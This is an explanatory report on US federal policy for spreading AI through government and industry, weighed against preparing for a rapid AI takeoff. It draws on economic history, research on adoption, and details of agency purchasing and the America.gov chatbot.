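# US policy to spread AI through government, industry and infrastructure, and its conflict with preparing for rapid AI progress

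## What are AI diffusion and AI takeoff?

The United States government promotes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in federal agencies, the armed forces, factories, state governments and public infrastructure. Economists call the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use *diffusion*. Some critics of the policy think that AI may soon enter a *takeoff*, a period in which its abilities grow rapidly, and they want the government to prepare for that first. Defenders answer that a country gains from a technology by using it widely, whoever makes the first breakthrough. The dispute is partly about the future and partly a result of people measuring different things under the same name.

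### The basic terms

*Adoption* happens when one organisation decides to use a technology and puts it to work. A café that installs a card reader and trains its staff to use it has adopted card payment. Once nearly every shop in the country has done the same, card payment has diffused.

A *general-purpose technology* is one that many sectors use and that benefits them only after they reorganise around it. The usual example is electricity, which powers refrigerators, lathes and hospital scanners. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of software developers, the large computing investments of the 1970s to 1990s likewise raised productivity only when accompanied by new workflows, new skills and decentralised decisions.

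A *model* is the trained program inside an AI product, such as the one that writes ChatGPT's answers. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and models lose that label quickly as better ones appear. *Compute* means the chips and computing time that developers need to train and run models. Training and running models use the same chips, so using more compute for one leaves less for the other.

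*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, like a temporary worker who could fill in for an accountant, a paralegal or a programmer. Definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight and adopts its own, which is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. The report also cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only by 2116. These dates are now stale, but the 69-year gap between two milestones that sound nearly alike shows how much the choice of definition matters.

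*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs have long been that much better than grandmasters, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have the same advantage in law, medicine and engineering too. The word is now ambiguous in Washington, because since September 2026 "Super Intelligence" has also been the federal government's official term for all AI, whatever its ability. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the change.

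### How a takeoff would work

People who expect a *takeoff* usually expect AI to cause it by doing more and more of AI research. Each advance would help produce the next, so progress would compound like interest, and in the fast versions the growth rate would also rise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the extreme case, an *intelligence explosion*, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so the idea has supporters inside the companies where it would happen.

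The mechanism of AI takeoff has two steps. First, AI systems become good enough at research to act as additional researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Second, these systems build better AI, which works faster and adds the equivalent of still more researchers. Software improvements can be used in this research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of construction and manufacturing.

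Several frictions work against the loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute and data. Some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Economists summarise the first friction, diminishing returns, in a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, each doubling of total research effort yields *r* doublings in how efficiently AI software uses its compute. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better software means more researchers:

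- If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, progress continues at a steady rate.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain. The estimates rest on limited data, and they acknowledge that this evidence would rule out a takeoff driven by software alone if experiments need proportionally more compute as models grow. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. AI researchers are also divided over the risks, the timing and even the possibility of such a loop, according to the interview and survey material in *AI Researchers' Views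 on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### Ability, use and output

People debating AI policy often conflate how capable the best models are, how widely people use AI, and how much output changes as a result. Sarma and colleagues similarly separate forecasts of when a capability will first exist, when it will be deployed in ordinary products and workflows, and when it will start to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

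An imaginary foundry that casts pump housings buys a model to find cracks in photographs of the castings. The model outperforms the human inspectors from the first week, but the foundry keeps its old workflow. Castings still sit in a pile until the end of the shift, an inspector still signs for every batch, and nobody tells the furnace crew which settings produced the cracks, so the number of good housings per shift stays the same. A year later the supplier delivers a much more capable model that catches twice as many faults. A survey would count the foundry as an AI user in both years, yet its output has not changed. To increase output, the foundry would have to inspect each casting as it leaves the mould and use the result to adjust the next pour. That would require new equipment on the line, new duties for the crew and probably some weeks of spoiled production.

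*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021. It found that plants tended to lose productivity after adopting AI, and that early adopters that survived the dip later grew faster. A one-standard-deviation rise in the paper's index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, a measure of output relative to all inputs combined. Stocks of half-finished goods also rose. At older plants, abandoning management practices that had previously worked accounted for roughly half of the productivity loss. The surveys are good evidence of how reorganising can lower productivity, but they predate ChatGPT and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

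AI use is hard to measure. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, cites Census data showing that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, and a survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that weighting the Census figure by employment raises it from 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The results also depend on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, reported use rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by the following February, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Much of that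 jump presumably came from the broader question. The wording then stayed the same, so the further rise to 40.7% by October 2026 looks like real growth.

Adopting AI does not necessarily raise a firm's output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, yet 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) puts deep adoption among large listed American companies at only 5.7% in 2025. It finds no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee, although the deepest adopters were around 6% more profitable than non-adopters. Both datasets end by January 2026, and models have improved a good deal since.

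A key disagreement between the two camps is how long such gaps last. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must follow this pattern, because software reaches users over the internet almost instantly, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. They add that a dangerous capability can matter before anyone uses it widely, and the history of electricity offers little guidance on that point.

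### Two strategies

A *diffusion strategy* is policy whose main aim is wide and productive use of AI. Shiva Goel and Matt Pearl argue for one in *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They praise the government for easing shortages of chips and energy, but argue that supply alone will not produce the custom-built combinations of software, hardware and organisational change that industrial firms often need. *Takeoff preparation* is policy whose main aim is to be ready for rapid growth in AI capability. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects.

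| | Diffusion strategy | Takeoff preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Wide and productive use of AI | Readiness for rapid growth in capability |
| Measure of success | Share of organisations using AI well; output per worker | Early warning; control of the most capable systems; for some, a lead over rivals |
| Time horizon | Years to decades | Months to a few years |
| Scarce resource | Skilled staff and managers able to reorganise work | Time to react; compute; knowledge of what happens inside the companies |
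| Typical tools | Government purchasing, training, technical standards, export promotion | Reporting duties, pre-release testing, security, chip controls, emergency plans |
| View of the leading AI companies | Suppliers whose products everyone else should use | The places where a takeoff would start, to back, guard or restrain |

People who want to prepare for takeoff can have opposite goals. Some want to win the AI race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, as the AI policy publication Transformer recounts in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Others want to slow the race down, and Chan and colleagues list coordinated agreements to delay or forgo certain capabilities among the options that a fast takeoff would leave less time for. Both groups might ask for better security at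 the leading AI companies but disagree about whether those companies should get more chips.

A government can promote AI diffusion and prepare for takeoff at the same time. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, takes credit for "accelerating responsible AI adoption across government and industry". It also encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government 30 days of access to models before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Any conflict between the two goals is over priorities, money and staff.

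### Who makes the policy

No single office runs American AI policy, and the powers that each strategy needs sit in different places.

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House science office under Michael Kratsios, drafts strategy and coordinates agencies. It helped to write the AI Action Plan of July 2025, but it has little money to spend.
- The Office of Management and Budget writes the rules that agencies follow when they buy and use AI, and it reviews their budget requests before Congress sees them.
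- The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office, negotiates contracts through which other agencies can buy AI products.
- The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the Census Bureau, which counts the businesses that use them.
- The Energy Department runs national laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers, and it leads the Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI.
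- The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces. Its AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, by Transformer's account.
- Congress controls the money. It can also write laws that bind companies nationwide and override those of the states.
- The states regulate business within their borders, run their own agencies and oversee many of the utilities that power data centres. President Trump set out to limit their AI laws in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute.

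### How takeoff ideas reached Washington

Worry about AGI had some influence on US officials even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That October, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Among the people behind the policy was Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT, according to Transformer, three ideas caught on among officials and their advisers: that AGI was only a few years off ("short timelines"), that it would arrive abruptly ("fast takeoffs"), and that the first country to build it would gain a lead its rivals could never undo (a "decisive strategic advantage"). Together, these ideas implied that the United States had to reach AGI before China and should use access to chips to hold China back. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology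 helped shape this thinking, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued in 2024 that allied democracies should scale up quickly while denying rivals key chips. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded both RAND and the Georgetown centre. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in an article sharply critical of the idea of an AI race with China.

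Several officials in the second Trump administration rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", though he said this before Chan and colleagues assembled their evidence in September 2026. Officials still spoke of a race, but with a different goal. The government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" in which the advantage goes to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

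## Why make the spread of AI a national goal?

The case for a diffusion strategy comes mostly from economic history. Several countries that led the world in a new technology gained less from it than rivals that used it more widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a theory on this pattern in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), and many who want Washington to promote AI use rely on his argument or a similar one.

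### Ding's theory

Ding started studying past industrial revolutions to find lessons for the competition over AI. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that he kept finding evidence against the usual explanation, which he calls the leading-sector account. In that account, a new technology creates a few fast-growing industries, and the country that dominates innovation in them gains a near-monopoly that helps it overtake its rivals. A government that believes this will fund cutting-edge research, train a small elite and try to keep its best technology from leaking abroad.

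Ding thinks the larger gains come from general-purpose technologies, and that they come late. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam power came only after 1830, according to an IMF article (2025). That was about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small to move the whole economy, and firms had to bring their workers into factories to get the full benefit. A delay that long gives other countries time to copy an invention, and if they do so before the gains arrive, the inventor's head start brings little advantage. Britain tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating, but many left anyway, according to *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), a student essay that draws on Ding.

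According to Ding, the countries that gain most from a technology have many people who can fit it to ordinary uses. He calls the education and training systems that produce these people "skill infrastructure". A mill owner who wanted a steam engine in 1800 needed a mechanic, rather than the engine's inventor, to choose the right size, connect it to the spinning frames and mend it when it broke. A country with brilliant engine designers and few such mechanics would have built excellent engines, but most of its mills would still have been powered by hand.

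The book applies this theory to three industrial revolutions. Five scholars discuss the cases, and Ding replies to them, in a journal roundtable, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*:

- In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers. Trade associations supported them and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes held lectures at night. Machinery spread through many industries.
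- In the Second, German chemists made the celebrated breakthroughs, but it was the United States that replaced Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. American firms also applied basic chemical processes across many industries.
- In the Third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, helped by formal degrees in computer science, and American productivity surged in the 1990s while Japan's challenge faded.

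A further chapter compares software-engineering skills and computerisation across a larger group of countries.

### What a few cases can prove

Germany and Japan are the most informative cases because they led important new industries and still did not become the leading economy. Britain is less informative because it led the most prominent industries of its day, cotton and steam, so both accounts predict its rise. The German and Japanese cases are enough to refute a rule that the leader in new industries always becomes the leading economy, but they cannot show how much diffusion matters compared with everything else that differed between the countries.

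David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because it had too few people. By his figures, it would have needed three times America's output per person. He also blames Japan's long avoidance of economic reform. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, since its total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, while China's was around 65% in 2025. Japan did come close, but these figures don't show that faster computerisation would have closed the rest of the gap.

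Ding drew his theory from these cases, so they cannot serve as an independent test of it. The comparison across more countries helps, but it covers only computing. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen complain that the book does not specify in advance which training institutions work, which makes it easy to credit whatever a successful country had. Ding accepts that he did not specify them, and says the institutions took a different form each time but did the same job.

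Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, doubts that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding cites research based on counting the classes of patent that use a technology's vocabulary, which gives an early but imperfect signal. Drezner's objection seems fairly weak for AI, which people already use in so many kinds of work. His other objection is harder to answer. If the gains from diffusion take decades, the politicians who pay for it will have left office by then.

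The cases are good evidence against relying only on a lead at the frontier. They are weaker evidence that any particular diffusion policy will make a country powerful, and they don't show whether AI will follow the same timetable.

### The argument applied to AI

Ding applies the theory to policy in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). He argues that national security officials are preparing for the wrong race, a sprint that ends within a few years and is won by the first country to build AGI. He expects a "diffusion marathon" and proposes a national strategy for it. If diffusion is the standard, the United States starts from a good position. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding told a Senate committee that China looked far from being a scientific superpower once one measured its capacity for diffusion.

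His advice in the roundtable is mostly about skills. He wants the government to fully carry out the workforce programmes of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. He also wants it to keep admitting Chinese students, who add to the US supply of AI engineers. He thinks officials influenced by the leading-sector account worry too much about innovations leaking to China.

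Firms have every reason to adopt a profitable technology themselves, but they tend to train too few engineers because those they train may leave for a competitor. This is one argument for government support. Ding adds that policies to spread a technology may lack a strong lobby even when they are worth more than policies that favour one key industry. Their benefits are spread across many people, while industry policies benefit a narrower group that is easier to organise.

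Others reached similar conclusions in 2025. *Rethinking the Global AI Race*, from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, rejects comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the moon landing because AI has no clear endpoint. It recommends changing education and workforce training and modernising institutions. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AGI was a distraction from the competition to put AI to use.

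The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most detailed account of why use lags behind invention. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity, and by "normal" they do not mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, summarise the thesis: AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and a long chain of events separates the two. They divide the chain into four stages, which Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, illustrates with software engineering:

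1. Developers improve the capabilities of models. This is happening quickly.
2. Companies turn the capabilities into products, such as coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision.
3. Early adopters learn how to use the products well, usually after using them badly for a while.
4. Whole industries reorganise. Firms might stop buying software that suits millions of customers and have AI write their own.

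Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and said in July 2026 that it had not really begun, even in software. His main precedent is the electric factory. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with electric power but did not get the big efficiency gain they hoped for. They took about 40 years to work out that they could supply electricity to machines anywhere in the factory, and so arrange it around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired people.

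Different factors limit the speed of each stage. One is reliability, which is different from accuracy. Suppose an AI agent completes 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70%, a firm can hand over those tasks and keep the rest. But if every task has a 30% chance of failure, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The finding is useful because ordinary accuracy scores don't show the difference.

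The figures on shallow use are less convincing now. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan put generative AI use at 40% of American adults but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. According to the 2025 guide, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly credit better products, but the rise also suggests that a single release can remove some of the delay they attribute to slow human habits.

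Narayanan strongly disagrees with those who want a national strategy of racing to AGI, because he thinks no single milestone will release AI's economic value. He thinks existing models already have most of the potential to create that value, and that people will realise it gradually even if the models stop improving.

### Several races at once

A government could accept all this and still care who leads at the frontier. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe five contests between the United States and China:

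- The race to innovate, including the race to AGI. American companies have a narrow lead, and Kahl and Mitre put China's best models only months behind. They want the government to secure computing power and energy for the companies, guard against theft and watch for surprises.
- The race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, where slow purchasing and a culture resistant to change hold the United States back.
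- The race to bring AI into the economy. They propose tax credits and grants for AI and robotics in manufacturing, logistics and energy, along with retraining for displaced workers.
- The race to supply the world's AI infrastructure. American firms prefer rich markets, so Kahl and Mitre recommend public financing for projects in developing countries.
- The "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should try to avoid. They recommend crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with Beijing.

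The list avoids the choice between a sprint and a marathon. It also shows how much a government would have to do at once, and it gives no rule for which race should get money or staff when two compete for them. Kahl and Mitre do say that as capable models become more widely available, the leader at the frontier may gain no decisive advantage, so victory will depend on who can use them.

The administration's reasons differ from Ding's. The AI Action Plan, quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, predicts that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will shape technical standards worldwide and gain both economically and militarily. According to Kahl and Mitre, David Sacks wants the world to run on American technology, and says America wins if 80% of the world uses it and loses if 80% uses China's.

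This argument is about sales abroad, while Ding's is about productivity at home. A country can succeed at the first without the second. In the 1980s Japan sold electronics to the world but computerised its own economy less thoroughly than the United States did. An America that supplied 80% of the world's AI while its own factories and hospitals made poor use of it would be winning by Sacks's definition but not by Ding's. The historical cases give little support for using world market share to predict which country will grow fastest, and it looks more like the leading-sector idea that Ding set out to replace. Market share does have other advantages, such as revenue and influence over standards.

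### Sacks's case against a rapid takeoff

The administration's second reason for its priorities was that takeoff looked unlikely. Sacks made this argument in a post on X in August 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5. He wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong"; Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post in full. He said these narratives predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave all others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He called the actual situation "Goldilocks", and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* took his main message to be that competition was spreading power among several companies.

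Sacks also had a political worry. The worst likely outcome, he wrote, would be a marriage of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control, and several strong competitors make that harder. One can share this preference for dispersed power whatever one thinks about takeoff. His observations about the technology are more of a mixture:

| What Sacks observed | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
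|---|---|---|
| The best models score about the same, and companies keep overtaking one another | A takeoff already under way at one company | A later takeoff, or one in which several companies speed up together |
| Models cannot set their own goals, and people must prompt them and check their work | AI already doing research on its own | How long this will remain true |
| Models specialise in areas such as coding and mathematics | One model becoming best at everything | A takeoff driven mainly by skill at coding and research |
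| Open models offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost | A lasting lead for any one company | Rapid growth across the whole field |
| Five large American companies compete at the frontier | A monopoly | The speed of progress, which competition may increase |
| Specialised applications solve "last mile" problems for customers | One company taking all the profit | The speed of progress |

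Most of the list concerns how evenly companies share the lead, but a takeoff depends on how fast they are all advancing. Companies can stay close together whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. A test for takeoff would need to show whether each advance was arriving sooner than the last, and whether AI was causing the change. Sacks offered no evidence on either question.

Sacks's best point is the need for human supervision, because a takeoff requires AI systems that can do research with little help. It was also the point most likely to go out of date, and researchers have since gathered evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Sacks wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". His post gave reasonable grounds for doubting that one company was already pulling away in August 2025, but it was a poor basis for a policy meant to last for years.

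### Is AI too different from electricity?

A more basic weakness of the historical analogy is that AI may be able to design better AI and reorganize workplaces to use it. People had to design better steam engines and rearrange factories for electric motors. If AI can do this work, its capabilities could improve much faster than those of any earlier technology, and the slow process of adoption could speed up as well.

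In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and spreads through its own replication. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding discusses the politics of training, the Japanese case and how useful his theory is to policymakers, but he doesn't address this question. He also says he fears that, after about seven years on the subject, his thinking has become too rigid to approach the reviewers' questions afresh.

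The question matters for his theory because skilled engineers were scarce in every earlier revolution, so the countries that trained more of them had an advantage. If AI systems could connect themselves to a hospital's records or redesign a warehouse's software, a country could get some of that skill by renting the model. Its system for training engineers would then matter less, and access to compute and the freedom to reorganise might matter more.

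Faster progress would also weaken the argument about copying. Suppose one country's AI is six months behind another's. If progress became ten times faster in both countries and the delay stayed the same, the follower would be behind by as much progress as now takes five years. It would still reach any given level six months after the leader, so the leader would gain only if it could do something decisive in that time.

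Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it could not do very much, at least economically. Their 2025 guide says that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems are largely outside the systems. Narayanan develops this point in the 2026 talk by separating four things that many people treat as one: AI that builds its own successor, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them automatically brings about the others. A new drug, for example, needs clinical trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, however clever its designer is.

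"Self-improvement" can mean a program that tries many small changes to a model and keeps those that work, which researchers have automated for years. It can also mean AI that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. Narayanan expected the early versions to help mostly with speed, efficiency and other qualities that a computer can check, and he doubted that AI was close to human creativity. That doubt looks weaker now, because AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in the autumn of 2026, after his talk. His distinction between checkable results and creativity holds up better, because a computer can check a proof.

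The reply about outside obstacles is a strong reason to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would transform the economy within weeks, but a weaker reason to expect the change to take decades. Some of the obstacles Narayanan lists, such as regulation and medical trials, depend on legislatures, patients and the passage of time, and a better model does little to speed them up. Better models could plausibly reduce others, including unreliability, the work of connecting models to existing systems, and models' lack of the unwritten knowledge that doctors and lawyers have, though nobody knows by how much.

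Narayanan's position has also shifted. The 2025 guide says the field is "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself and that the framework would hold even if such AI arrived, although a footnote says the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that self-improvement was achievable in the lab, and that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurred. He still expected economic change to take decades. His disagreement with people who expect a takeoff is now less about what might happen inside an AI company and more about how quickly that would change the world outside it.

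The economic case does not settle whether a takeoff would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can keep AI systems under control even if the systems' goals do not match their own, and that doing so does not seem especially hard. They say a reader can consistently accept their economic case and reject this one. Such a reader would want the government to promote the use of AI and also prepare for what the most advanced systems might do before most people use them.

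## How does Washington push AI into federal agencies?

The White House set out its programme in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which groups 103 recommendations into three pillars. "Accelerate Innovation" covers regulation, research, workers and the government's own use of AI. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers data centres, chips and electricity. "Lead in International Diplomacy and Security" covers exports, alliances and dangerous capabilities.

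Most of the recommendations about using AI are in the innovation pillar, despite its name. They include removing rules that slow adoption, teaching workers to use AI, bringing it into factories and making AI easier for agencies to buy. The export recommendations concern use by foreign customers, and infrastructure supports both invention and use.

### The plan after a year

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked the government's progress on every recommendation up to 27 August 2026. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) gives these totals:

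- 7 completed
- 54 partly implemented
- 9 in progress
- 33 that nobody could verify from public evidence

The auditors counted a recommendation as completed only if an agency had finished a public administrative output. Most of their evidence is material such as guidance, requests for information, funding announcements and purchasing arrangements. A recommendation could therefore count as completed before it had helped anyone. The 33 unverifiable recommendations may not all be failures, because some of the work may be secret.

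Issuing a document is easier than producing a result because an agency can usually do it alone. A data centre needs permits, builders, investors and a power company, and an export deal needs a foreign buyer. The audit shows the same gap in one area after another:

| Goal | What agencies had issued or started | What was still missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Better purchasing of AI | Shared contracts and a shared AI platform | Much evidence that purchases had improved |
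| Trained workers | A guide to AI literacy, an apprenticeship website, about $50 million in grants | Much evidence of workers trained |
| Tested models | Published evaluations of several Chinese models | Any sign of how agencies use the findings |
| New data centres | Permitting help for two projects; several federal sites selected | A completed data centre, or shorter permitting times |
| A stronger power grid | A $1.9 billion funding offer; an order to six regional grid operators | New transmission capacity |
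| Exports of American AI | A programme with 78 applications | Named export packages, or financing for them |

A programme that gives researchers access to compute has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The plan also proposed a financial market in compute, but the government has not created one.

Thirteen months is too short to judge a policy on data centres, and the Wilson Center blames the slow delivery mostly on how hard it has become to build in America. Delays in training and purchasing are harder to excuse, because an agency could show results in those areas within a year.

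### The budget office's rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. President Trump had by then revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, but OMB kept much of the existing structure, including chief AI officers and public inventories of AI uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

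Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer leads the work in each agency, and agencies write strategies for adopting AI. The memorandum sets stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects interests such as someone's civil rights or safety. For example, relying on a model to reject disability claims would be a high-impact use, but using the same model to summarise meetings would not. Agencies must report how they test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their effects, monitor them and handle appeals.

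The Biden administration's rules had covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. If a model scores a claim and an official reads both the score and the file before deciding, the score may well influence the decision without being its principal basis, so the agency could now treat the system as lower-risk.

The practical effect looks modest so far. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those with the old designation received the new one. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement, and upgraded eight. Compliance is a bigger problem. For more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation in 2025, agencies omitted some of the required information about risk management. Some agencies may have safeguards they did not report, but outsiders cannot tell which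 agencies those are.

M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. Before a purchase, agencies should bring together technical, legal and contracting staff and study the market. The contract should cover who owns the data, how the supplier protects privacy, and how the agency can avoid "lock-in", where switching suppliers becomes too costly. Agencies should monitor the system for as long as they use it.

### Shared contracts and a shared platform

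The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates terms that other agencies can order under, so that each agency does not have to negotiate alone. It launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025. In July the budget office told agencies to buy more through GSA, and in August GSA reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

GSA, the government's purchasing office, also runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can use several companies' models for chat and administrative work. GSA staff test the models repeatedly, partly to see whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the platform. GSA told the auditors that it preferred to pay for usage instead of buying a licence for every employee, because it did not expect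 most employees to use the platform extensively.

Shared deals leave many agencies dependent on a few suppliers. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reports that the defense secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively ended its work with other parts of the government too. An agency that had built its routines around Anthropic's model would have had to rebuild them because of a dispute it had no part in. USAi reduces this risk by offering several models.

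### America.gov

The administration's most visible project is America.gov, a website with a chatbot for the public. Trump launched it on 29 September 2026, the same day he ordered officials to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site, and GSA operates it. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. It answers questions using information from 29,000 government websites and links to the original pages (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). People can ask how to replace a Social Security card, compare Medicare plans or register a business.

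At launch the site could only give information (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026). Someone who used it to learn how to replace a card still had to apply through the old system. The site's developers promise that people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals in one place by early 2027. This will be much harder than giving information, because the chatbot will have to work with agencies' separate record systems. Trump signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to Robles in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (2026).

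Google hopes to help 100 million people get federal services faster, Kelly wrote in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (2026). That number is a goal and does not measure how many people use America.gov.

When it launched, the chatbot contradicted some of Trump's claims and said that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. It soon began declining some political questions, though it still debunked other claims, and the change led to speculation that the administration had interfered, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A single chatbot in front of 29,000 websites lets its operators change what the public reads about a subject without editing any of the sites.

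### One purchase, from need to use

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool to help local communities write hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a town will reduce damage from floods, fires and other disasters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined this purchase and 12 others. Federal purchases of this kind go through six steps and can stall at any of them.

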